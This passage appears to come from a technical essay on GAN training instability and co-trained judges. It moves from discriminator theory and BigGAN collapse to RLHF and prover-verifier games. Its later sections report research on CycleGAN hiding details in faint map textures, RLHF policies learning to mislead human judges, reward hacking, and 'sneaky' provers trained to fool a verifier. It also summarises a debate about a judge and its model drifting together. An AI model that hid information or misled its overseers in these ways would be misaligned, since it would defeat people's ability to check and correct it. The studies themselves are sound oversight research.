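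Arjovsky and Bottou traced this to the same thinness. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel colour image can reach only a thin sheet in a space with 12,288 dimensions, and real images probably lie on a thin sheet too. Two such sheets almost never share a whole stretch, just as two curves on a page usually cross at only a few points. A perfect discriminator can therefore give 1 to nearly every real image and 0 to nearly every generated one, and its score can be constant in a small region around each image.

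Such a discriminator gives the generator no direction. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the discriminator's scores and slopes are within ε of the perfect ones, the generator's gradient is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where M limits how strongly the generator's parameters affect its images. At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.11M, and at ε = 0.01 it is 0.01M. Further training of the discriminator keeps shrinking it.

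Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative objective, which raises log D, does not solve this. Its derivative is the slope of D divided by D. Against a nearly perfect discriminator, the slope and D are both close to zero, so a small error in either can change the result greatly. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), which summarises Arjovsky and Bottou's results, reports that the original objective leads to vanishing gradients and the alternative leads to instability.

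The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same defect. In the one-parameter GAN it is log 2 for every nonzero θ, so it doesn't fall as the generator approaches the data. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest total, over all ways of moving one distribution onto the other, of the amount moved multiplied by how far it travels. In the one-parameter GAN it is |θ|, so it falls from 1 to 0.01 as θ does.

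Calculating the cheapest way to move millions of images would be impractical, but a mathematical identity turns the problem back into a GAN:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{D \text{ with slope at most } 1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise } z}[D(G(z))] \Big)$$

A Wasserstein GAN trains its discriminator on this difference and limits how steep its scores can be, so they can't jump from 0 to 1 and stay flat on both sides. To separate two distant groups of images as far as possible, the scores must change steadily between them, which gives the generator a slope to follow. Training this discriminator for longer therefore gives the generator better guidance, whereas longer training in the original GAN makes the guidance worse.

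Limiting the discriminator's slope, as a Wasserstein GAN does, solves the vanishing gradient but doesn't stop the training from circling. In the one-parameter GAN, the best slope under the limit is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so the discriminator has to flip from one to the other just as the generator reaches the correct value, 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a Wasserstein GAN generally doesn't converge on this example with the usual fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. They acknowledged that a popular version that penalises slopes different from 1 has still worked well in practice.

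As another remedy, Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated images. The noise thickens the two sheets until they overlap, so the discriminator can't separate them perfectly and its scores vary smoothly between them. Engineers can reduce the noise as training goes on. Mescheder and colleagues proved that noise makes the one-parameter GAN converge under the original GAN loss. The gradient penalty began as an approximation to adding noise. These remedies all make the discriminator smoother.

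Finite training data, like thin sheets, can make a discriminator too good. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out that a finite set of real images and a finite set of generated ones will almost certainly have no image in common, even if both come from the same distribution. In that case the generator is perfect and the correct score for every image is 0.5, but a flexible discriminator trained on the two sets still learns to separate them and gives the generated images lower scores.

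### When an old exploit comes back

Image discriminators forget old flaws, much as language-model discriminators do in Ma and colleagues' account. Training on newer images can also shift the scores of old ones, and if a flawed image's score rises, training doesn't correct it until the generator makes images with that flaw again.

In Metz and colleagues' ring experiment, the discriminator correctly raised its score for a cluster that the generator had left, because the cluster was part of the real data. But raising its score for an old flaw is an error. Researchers in continual learning, who study networks that learn one task after another, call losing earlier learning in this way catastrophic forgetting. In their terms, each new version of the generator is a new task for the discriminator, and ordinary GAN training does not train it on the old tasks again.

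Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues at Apple ran into this problem in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016). They wanted to train a network to estimate gaze from photographs, using computer-generated pictures of eyes whose gaze direction was known. A *refiner* network, which acts as the generator, made the pictures look like photographs, while an extra loss kept it from changing them too much. They warned that training the discriminator only on the refiner's latest pictures could make training diverge and let the refiner reintroduce flaws that the discriminator no longer detected.

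They kept a buffer of the refiner's past pictures and drew half of the discriminator's generated examples from it, the same split that Ma and colleagues later used for text. After each update, they replaced the same number of buffered pictures, chosen at random, with new ones. They could reuse old pictures because any picture the refiner has made is still a refined picture, so its label stays correct.

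A buffer like this only slows the discriminator's forgetting. If it holds 50 batches and each update replaces 1% of it, half of the pictures from any given moment are gone after 69 updates and more than 99% after 500. The buffer would therefore give almost no protection against an exploit that returns after thousands of updates.

In a test with 1,000 images, people distinguished Shrivastava and colleagues' refined pictures from real ones 51.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A gaze estimator trained on the refined pictures came within 7 degrees of the true direction on 87.2% of test photographs, compared with 64.9% for one trained on as many unrefined pictures. These results are for the whole method, which also used a discriminator that judged small patches instead of whole pictures.

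Replay addresses forgetting but probably won't stop the circling. If half of the discriminator's generated samples in the one-parameter GAN come from five steps earlier, the discriminator reacts later to each move, and the squared distance from equilibrium eventually grows by about 3% per step instead of 1%. This is a harsh test, because a discriminator with a single slope can't remember different past generators separately, but it shows why engineers often need both a penalty and a buffer.

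### Is there an end point to reach?

The one-parameter GAN has a Nash equilibrium at (0, 0), but unpenalised training fails to reach it. A more realistic GAN may have no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that there is none in their bell-curve example, where the generator's curve can't be as wide as the real data's. Their proofs cover the original GAN, a broad family of variants, and two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, though one of the Wasserstein results applies only to data made up of single numbers. The proofs use a simple linear generator, so they don't establish how often an equilibrium is missing in GANs trained on photographs.

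Their experiments with frozen discriminators showed that successfully trained GANs had not reached an equilibrium either. That raises the question of why joint training had seemed to settle. Farnia and Ozdaglar's answer is that a Nash equilibrium asks too much. It requires the generator to have no better option while the discriminator stands completely still. In a GAN the generator moves and the discriminator then responds, so they proposed a *proximal equilibrium*, which allows for a limited response. It is a Nash equilibrium of a modified game with the value function

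$$V^{\text{prox}}(G, D) = \max_{\tilde D}\; V(G, \tilde D) - \|\tilde D - D\|^2$$

The discriminator can move from D to any $\tilde D$ that raises the value function, but it incurs a penalty for the distance it moves. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes a scale set by the strength of this penalty. If the penalty is extremely strong, the discriminator can't respond, and the definition of equilibrium becomes that of a Nash equilibrium. If there is no penalty, it becomes that of a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and the other gives its best reply.

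The one-parameter GAN shows what the change does. If the distance between two discriminators is the difference in their slopes, the best response to θ moves the slope from ψ to ψ + θ/2, and the modified value function works out as

$$\psi\theta + \frac{\theta^2}{4}$$

The new term penalizes the generator for its distance from the data. With simultaneous steps of 0.1 and no gradient penalty, the squared distance now eventually shrinks by about 4% per step. This resembles the unrolled training of Metz and colleagues, which also accounts for the discriminator's response before updating the generator. Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed training GANs directly on the modified objective, and proved that the best generator of a Wasserstein GAN is part of a proximal equilibrium.

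The idea also explains how a GAN can be stable in joint training but collapse when its discriminator stops learning. Changes that would help the generator against a fixed discriminator don't help if the discriminator adapts, so the generator stays roughly where it is. Once the discriminator is frozen, those changes do help, and the generator moves away.

### What stability cost BigGAN

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGAN on ImageNet with much larger networks and batches than earlier GANs had used. The images improved greatly, but settings that had been stable at small scale began to collapse:

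| Images per batch | Parameters | Updates before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 81.5 million | No collapse in 1,000,000 | 15.30 |
| 1,024 | 81.5 million | No collapse in 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 | 81.5 million | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| 2,048 | 173.5 million | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| 2,048, with the final design | 158.3 million | 165,000 | 8.51 |

The last two rows are averages over eight runs. Brock and colleagues saved copies of the networks during training and reported the scores of the copy saved just before the collapse.

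The generator showed a warning sign of collapse. In a few of its layers, the largest factor by which the layer could stretch its input grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Training still collapsed after several attempts to hold this factor down, so its growth seems to have been at most part of the cause.

Penalizing the discriminator's gradients on real images, at the standard strength of 10, made training stable but lowered the Inception Score by 45%. This score uses an image classifier and rises when each generated image clearly belongs to a category and the images cover many categories. At a strength of 1, the lowest that prevented sudden collapse, the score still fell by 20%. Three other ways of restricting the discriminator showed the same pattern. Brock and colleagues therefore trained their networks without this penalty and stopped early, accepting that a collapse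 would come later.

Brock and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator had memorised its training images. It correctly classified more than 98% of them but only 50–55% of ImageNet images it had not seen, about as good as guessing. The generator trained with it still produced very good images. They thought the memorisation was compatible with the discriminator's role, which is to supply a useful training signal, not to generalise.

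Branwen claims that GANs are unstable because developers train them on too little data. ImageNet is small enough for a large discriminator to memorise, which fits his view. But the discriminators memorised the training set under every restriction Brock and colleagues applied, and the strongly restricted ones did not collapse. Memorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the collapses, though it may make them more likely.

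### Does stability still cost that much?

The R3GAN experiments give reason to think that part of the cost came from the methods available in 2018. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined two older ideas. The first is to score generated images relative to real ones:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(D(G(z)) - D(x)\big)\big]$$

A high score here marks an image as generated, following Mescheder and colleagues' convention. Apart from the sign of the scores, this is the Bradley–Terry loss that GAD's discriminator uses to compare a student's answer with its teacher's.

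Huang and colleagues explain why comparing each generated image with a particular real one should keep the generator's output varied. An ordinary discriminator can separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can succeed by moving all its output just across that boundary in one place. Pairing keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator gains by covering them all. Earlier theory had shown that the paired loss has no local minima where the generator is stuck with missing modes. Huang and colleagues proved that training can still fail to converge when the data is concentrated near a single point, much as in the one-parameter GAN.

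The second idea is the gradient penalty, which they applied to generated images as well as real ones. They tested the combinations on the stacked digits, with their 1,000 possible combinations:

| Loss | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | Diverged | 693 combinations found |
| Relative scores | Diverged | 1,000 combinations found |

The two failures are consistent with the theory, which guarantees convergence with either penalty only near the solution. Early in training, generated images look nothing like real ones, so a penalty on real images has little effect on the discriminator's slopes around generated images. Huang and colleagues saw those slopes explode when training diverged, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Penalising both kinds of image made training stable and the relative scores added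 variety, so the table shows that instability and low variety are separate problems.

Stable training then allowed a simpler design. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 on a standard set of face images in their test. Removing its many special features raised the FID to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and replacing the old networks with more modern ones of about the same size lowered it to 7.05. Most of the improvement came from the new networks, and the loss helped mainly by keeping them trainable.

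After full training, R3GAN had an FID of 2.75 on faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 (lower is better). On ImageNet images 64 pixels square, this stable GAN was better than BigGAN-deep on both quality and variety. Its FID was 2.09 against 4.06, and its recall, which measures how much of the real data's variety the generated images cover, was 0.59 against 0.48. Many diffusion models reach a recall of about 0.63.

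Brock and colleagues trained BigGAN on ImageNet images 128 pixels square and larger, while Huang and colleagues haven't tested R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 pixels. A penalty on real images was enough to stabilise BigGAN but not Huang and colleagues' training on stacked digits. The two studies' networks and losses differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Stabilising training now has smaller drawbacks, but R3GAN's networks are convolutional, and its recipe may not transfer to standard transformers like the one that diverged in Lin, Yang and colleagues' experiments.

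### What carries over to other co-trained judges

A judge that is too weak gets exploited, and one that is too strong may give no useful guidance. Fuge (2025) produced both failures in a teaching notebook, *GAN Training Pitfalls*, by changing only the two networks' learning rates while training on a ring of clusters. When the discriminator's learning rate was 100 times the generator's, the samples ended with a diversity score of 0.06. When the generator's rate was ten times the discriminator's, the score was 0.34. In another run, Fuge limited how sharply the discriminator's output could change, and diversity reached 4.6. That run also used different learning rates and lasted twice as long, so the limit may not explain all of the improvement.

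An overpowering judge causes a different problem in language-model training, where the policy gets no derivatives from the judge that could vanish. GRPO rescales each group's scores, so eight answers with scores between −10.02 and −9.98 produce updates as large as eight with scores between −2 and 2, even if the tiny differences are only noise. This is close to what happens to GANs under the log D objective, and it may be one reason a larger discriminator made GAD's student worse. A slope limit has no exact counterpart for text, because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so developers are left with blunter methods, such as pausing the judge's training when it gets too accurate.

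Updating the judge more often doesn't fully stabilize training either. In the one-parameter GAN without a penalty, five discriminator updates per generator update shorten each lap from 63 generator steps to 28, but the parameters keep circling the solution. Training is less stable still when each network takes 25 steps in a row while the other waits. If the parameters start at (1, 0), θ goes from 1 to −5.25 and then to 21.3, and the distance from the solution roughly quadruples every round.

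Iterated RLHF also takes long turns, but this arithmetic overestimates its risk, because a refreshed reward model doesn't have to reverse its scores the way a discriminator does. The danger in RLHF is that the policy moves so far in one turn that it can't recover, as Wolf and colleagues found.

Replaying old examples takes the least extra work of these protections, because their labels remain correct. An old generated image is still a generated image, and an old comparison between two answers still records which one a labeller preferred. Replay helps prevent known exploits from returning, whether in images or in a language model's answers, but it doesn't protect against exploits the model has yet to find.

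Developers who stop a run early, as Brock and colleagues did, also need to know when to stop, and the judge's loss is a poor guide. In Fuge's runs, the loss ended at 1.37 with the slow discriminator and 1.38 with the limited one. Both are close to 1.39, the loss of a discriminator that gives everything a score of 0.5. The slow discriminator had learned too little to tell the samples apart, while in the run with the limited discriminator the samples had become hard to tell apart. Brock and colleagues could distinguish good training from bad with scores from a separate image classifier. Ye and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o's ratings to choose which version of GAD's student to keep.

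## What does a judge that keeps retraining still miss?

Engineers who check a GAN with a model from outside the training loop can find flaws that the discriminator failed to remove despite updating at every step. Other failures come from the cues a judge relies on or the labels it learns from.

### Flaws that a second classifier finds

At the ideal end point of GAN training, the discriminator scores everything 0.5 because generated images are indistinguishable from real ones. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how far actual generators were from that point. They collected 720,000 images, half of them real and half generated by 20 copies of a GAN called ProGAN, each trained on photographs of a different category. They trained a standard image classifier to tell the two halves apart, then tested it on images from ten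 generators it had not been trained on.

They scored the classifier by average precision, which measures how consistently it ranks generated images as more fake than real ones. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

| Generator | Type | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | GAN | 99.6% |
| StarGAN | GAN | 98.2% |
| CycleGAN | GAN | 93.5% |
| GauGAN | GAN | 89.5% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 84.5% |
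| IMLE | Trained without a discriminator | 98.4% |
| CRN | Trained without a discriminator | 98.2% |
| SITD | Brightens dark photographs | 97.2% |
| DeepFake | Swaps faces | 89.0% |
| SAN | Sharpens low-resolution images | 70.5% |

The same classifier reached 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues had finished their original experiments. *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot...for now* (2021) independently repeated almost all of the original experiments and got slightly better results.

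Part of the explanation is that these generators make a small image and enlarge it in stages. One way to double a row of pixels is to insert blanks between them and fill the blanks with a learned filter. If the filter is slightly uneven, a plain grey area might alternate between brightness levels of 100 and 101. A person can't see this, but a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly an image repeats at each spacing, shows it as a bright dot. Wang and colleagues averaged the transforms of up to 2,000 images from each generator and found such dots or lines for most generators but none for real photographs. ProGAN and BigGAN had relatively few, yet the classifier still identified ProGAN images perfectly after blurring and compression, so repeating patterns can't be the only trace.

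The discriminators may have detected these traces. The classifier learned only from ProGAN's images, but it did almost perfectly on images from IMLE and CRN, which were trained without a discriminator. This suggests that the traces come from building blocks the generators share. A discriminator could detect such a trace in every image, but training against it might not remove the trace, because the generator's network may be unable to make an image without it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether ProGAN's discriminator detected the traces.

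Li and colleagues' one-step image model is a clearer case of a blind spot, because replacing the fixed part of its discriminator improved the images.

The classifier's scores tracked visual quality weakly for BigGAN and StarGAN and hardly at all for the others, so the traces it detected may not matter to someone who only wants attractive pictures. Wang and colleagues also warned that detection might not last. No GAN of the time trained until its generator beat the discriminator, and they noted that generated images could become indistinguishable from real ones if one did.

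The generators in these tests date from 2020 or earlier and share a convolutional design, so the percentages don't apply to the diffusion models and transformers of 2026. That year, both Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues could still tell their own models' output from the reference data, but neither group tested whether a detector trained on one current model works on others.

### Information hidden in a map

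CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studies a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Generator F turns a photograph into a map, and generator G turns a map into a photograph. Two discriminators, one for maps and one for photographs, train alongside the generators to keep their output realistic. A further loss is meant to make the map reflect what is in the photograph. It penalises the difference between a photograph x and G(F(x)), the photograph that G rebuilds from F's map.

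The photographs G rebuilt from maps were nearly identical to the originals, even though many photographs, with different roof colours and tree positions, fit the same map. In one case G reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast, they found that F was storing the missing details as a faint texture in parts of the map that had looked empty.

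Chu and colleagues tested how fragile the texture was by adding noise to the maps. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any larger amount did, and JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had little effect, so the hidden information was in the finest detail. They could also start from almost any map and find an invisible change that made G produce a photograph of their choice. The necessary change shrank during training, which means G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals while F was learning to produce them.

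It isn't clear why the map discriminator failed to stop this. The real map that Chu and colleagues examined lacked the texture, so the discriminator could have learned from the reference data that the texture was wrong. Perhaps the texture was too faint for the discriminator's network to detect. Or, since F trains on the sum of the two losses, the discriminator may have penalised the texture by less than F gained from the rebuilding loss. Wu and colleagues' music policy exploited a sum of rewards in a similar way when it wrote invalid chords. The discriminator's scores for these maps might have settled the question, but Chu and colleagues did not report them.

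"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" suggests giving the map an extra channel where the generator F could store the details openly, which would remove the incentive to hide them. A more sensitive discriminator might only lead F to hide them in a fainter signal.

### Telling the two sides apart by the wrong cue

A discriminator can also tell generated samples from reference samples by features unrelated to quality. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated robot arms that learned tasks such as lifting a block. They trained the arms with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a discriminator compared camera images of the robot with images from 100 human demonstrations.

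Early in training the robot moves clumsily, and the discriminator can identify it by its movements alone. As the robot improves, its movements become a less useful cue, and the discriminator has to rely more on other differences that the robot can't change, such as the colour of the gripper or the starting positions of irrelevant objects. The reward in this set-up is −log(1 − D), so if the discriminator gives every image of the robot a score D of 0.01, the reward is about 0.01 whether or not the robot lifts the block. Retraining doesn't help, because each new batch of images contains the same irrelevant difference.

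Żołna and colleagues showed this by adding two extra blocks to the lifting task. The discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It scored those demonstrations near 1 but scored 25 new human demonstrations below 0.5, classing them as the robot's. When the researchers started the robot's training episodes from the demonstrators' layouts, so that the discriminator could no longer identify the robot by the blocks' positions, the robot performed much better.

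Their remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode, before either the human or the robot has done much. Anything that separates the two sides in those frames is probably irrelevant to the task. If L is the ordinary discriminator objective, $s_E$ and $s_A$ are images from the expert and the agent, and $\hat s_E$ and $\hat s_A$ are images from the opening frames, the discriminator maximises

$$L(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy on } \hat s_E, \hat s_A \ge \tfrac12\big]\, L(\hat s_E, \hat s_A)$$

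The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Whenever the discriminator can tell the opening frames apart at least as well as guessing, the last term pushes it to forget how. With a maximum possible reward of 200, the best results in the first 12 hours of training were approximately:

| Task | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 165 | 155 |
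| Lift a block with two irrelevant blocks nearby | 30 | 180 |

Both versions also ended the robot's episodes early once it seemed to be succeeding, so successful behaviour stayed rare in its data and remained a useful cue. The constraint made little difference on the plain task but nearly all the difference on the harder one. Ordinary ways of limiting a discriminator, such as the smoothness restrictions used on image GANs, can't replace it, because the discriminator has to detect the position of the relevant block. But the method needs a designer who knows which data contains no sign of the task.

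Żołna and colleagues thought the problem may be worse for robots than for image GANs, since an image generator controls every pixel and can remove any difference its network can represent. A language model also controls its whole answer, so it can usually change the cue, but doing so may not improve the answer. For example, Damani and colleagues' policy kept changing the length of its stories. Ma and colleagues' discriminators may likewise have recognised the teacher's answers partly by their typical length and phrasing.

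### When the labeller is wrong

A discriminator's labels are always correct, but a refreshed reward model learns from people's judgements, which can be wrong. The effect of these mistakes depends on whether they favour one kind of answer.

Each refreshed reward model learns any systematic errors in its labellers' choices. Suppose labellers often guess, but still choose a correct answer over a wrong one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the correct answer ends up log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, ahead. If a policy learns to write wrong answers so persuasively that labellers choose them 60% of the time, the wrong answer ends up ahead by the same amount. Collecting ten times as many labels makes both estimates more precise, but in the second case it makes the reward model more reliably favour the wrong answer.

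Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. They used two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In one, a language model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They ran RLHF on 7-billion-parameter models, then paid people to judge outputs for 250 questions, from before and after the training. Each person had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and didn't know which model had produced it.

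For the question task, they trained against two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because the judges in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs judged correct, before and after |
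|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, people judging a two-way choice were right less than half the time. The question-answering models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming models wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' own tests but failed others.

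Wen and colleagues did not refresh their reward models, so their result is evidence about the labels a refresh would collect, not about refreshing itself. There is also reason to doubt the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage, and that the policy received only its opening, about 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged 86–88% of the questions unanswerable from the shortened passages. In their rerun of the original set-up, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. When the policy can't work out the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy has little to learn except persuasion.

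Chandna and colleagues then reran the general reward model experiment with a newer language model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas the original policy's had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, although the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

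Wen and colleagues' first author told Chandna and colleagues that the missing passage reflected an earlier study, whose human judges also couldn't read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. They did not repeat the study with human judges, test the task-specific reward model, or rerun the programming task, where the program cut off roughly a third of the prompts. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but it remains unclear how strongly that incentive affects policies trained with ordinary RLHF. Their rerun suggests that a policy with enough information often gains more by being right than by misleading people.

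The faulty set-up is still a useful example of what retraining can't fix. A reward model that never receives the passage can't learn which answers are correct, and a refresh would only give it newer arguments to score without the passage. Labellers with too little time to check an answer have a similar problem.

### Can a judge and the model it judges go wrong together?

In the online discussion about AI systems that check one another's work, where participants disagreed about GAN collapse, one participant had a broader worry about a supervisor model that learns how to measure another model's output while that model learns to score well on the measure. The two could reach an equilibrium in which both have drifted away from what people would call good output, and nothing in training would push either one back.

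In a GAN, real images counteract this kind of drift because they keep entering the discriminator's training data labelled as real, whatever the generator does. Labellers have the same role in RLHF, as long as the policy's output doesn't mislead them. The risk is higher when a judge's training data depends on its own earlier scores, as in Liu and colleagues' GAN-RM. CycleGAN's two generators, F and G, drifted together on a small scale. Each adapted to the other's faint signals, which made those signals more useful, and the realism discriminators didn't prevent it.

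The participants also disagreed about how well researchers understand this problem. A second participant thought the outcome would depend on how developers divide up the work and how well people can evaluate one system when another is questioning it. This participant compared the situation to people who know nothing about software overseeing the senior engineers building Amazon, when each engineer cares only about looking good that day. The engineers could criticise one another's proposals and suggest tests, but a layperson probably couldn't settle an argument between two of them. On this view, organisations get good results from experts by building trust over years.

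The first participant proposed judging systems by concrete measurements. If an engineer claims that a change will cut a website's response time by a certain amount, people can check that without understanding the code. This is sensible when results are quick to measure and hard to fake, but it leaves out work whose effects take years to appear.

The second participant was fairly optimistic that mutual checking would keep working for systems somewhat beyond human ability. They would have accepted a claim of 75% confidence that the problem won't arise, but thought 99% would be hard to defend. The first participant declined to give a number.

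### Retraining with known answers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) provides the best evidence that retraining a judge against deliberate deception can work. The judge, called the *verifier*, is a small language model that scores solutions to grade-school math problems. A larger model, the *prover*, writes the solutions, and its prompt tells it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. A program checks correctness by comparing each final answer with the known one.

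Each round has two stages:

1. A new verifier trains on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with the correct solution always the winner.
2. A new prover, starting from the original model, trains with PPO against that verifier until its wrong solutions score as high as its correct ones, or for a fixed number of steps.

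Only the training mixture carries over between rounds. This resembles the setup that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, who restarted the policy each round and pooled all the comparisons.

The prover's reward depends on how its solution scores relative to other solutions to the same problem. A solution that scores below the average gets −1. A solution that scores above the average gets its margin over the average as a reward if its correctness matches the prover's role, and the same amount as a penalty if it doesn't. So a wrong solution that scores 1.5 above average gets 1.5 in the sneaky role and −1.5 in the helpful role.

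Kirchner and colleagues wanted two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, whichever prover of the same type wrote it. They proved that both hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first and the prover gives its best reply. This order fits the aim of producing a judge that can withstand the strongest attack. GANs are intended to use the opposite order, with the discriminator replying to the generator. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function, which isn't true of real language models.

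In practice the verifier became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained fresh sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, and the provers needed more and more steps to find an exploit. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pre-training compute, but one with a thousandth remained exploitable for several rounds. The helpful prover also solved more problems correctly over the rounds.

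They then had people check the solutions under time pressure. For comparison, they had also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and people became slower and less accurate at checking them. Over the rounds of the verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, and ended up about as good as they were with the original model's. The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only on correctness. People also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed.

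The game worked only with some verifier sizes and rewards. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one the same size as the prover did not become more robust. A reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't match its role also trained less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed distinct styles with this reward, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning about correctness. If so, this is the language-model counterpart of the memorised block positions, and it happened even though every label was right.

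They also ran a version without roles, in which the prover maximised the verifier's score, as a policy does in ordinary RLHF. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, and they added its right and wrong solutions from throughout the round to the next verifier's training data. Overoptimisation generally began later in each successive round, and some verifiers eventually lasted all 8,000 steps without it. People did not get noticeably better at judging these solutions, though this result again comes from a flawed pilot. Retraining on correct labels seems to be enough to make a judge more robust, but the roles may be needed to make the output easier for people to check.

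Known answers matter because the sneaky prover's best solutions are the ones a human labeller would get wrong. If the hurried human checkers had supplied the labels, some persuasive wrong solutions would have entered the next verifier's training data as correct, and the verifier would have learned to accept more like them. Because a program supplies the labels, those solutions instead teach the next verifier to catch mistakes the last one missed. Cooper's rule-checked labels give its reward model a similar safeguard.

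However, the program checks only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct, so the verifier isn't directly trained to reject it. Many questions people ask chatbots also have no answer that a program can check. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model that learns to write legibly on checkable problems will do the same on those questions, but they trained on a single set of easy mathematics problems and did not test this.
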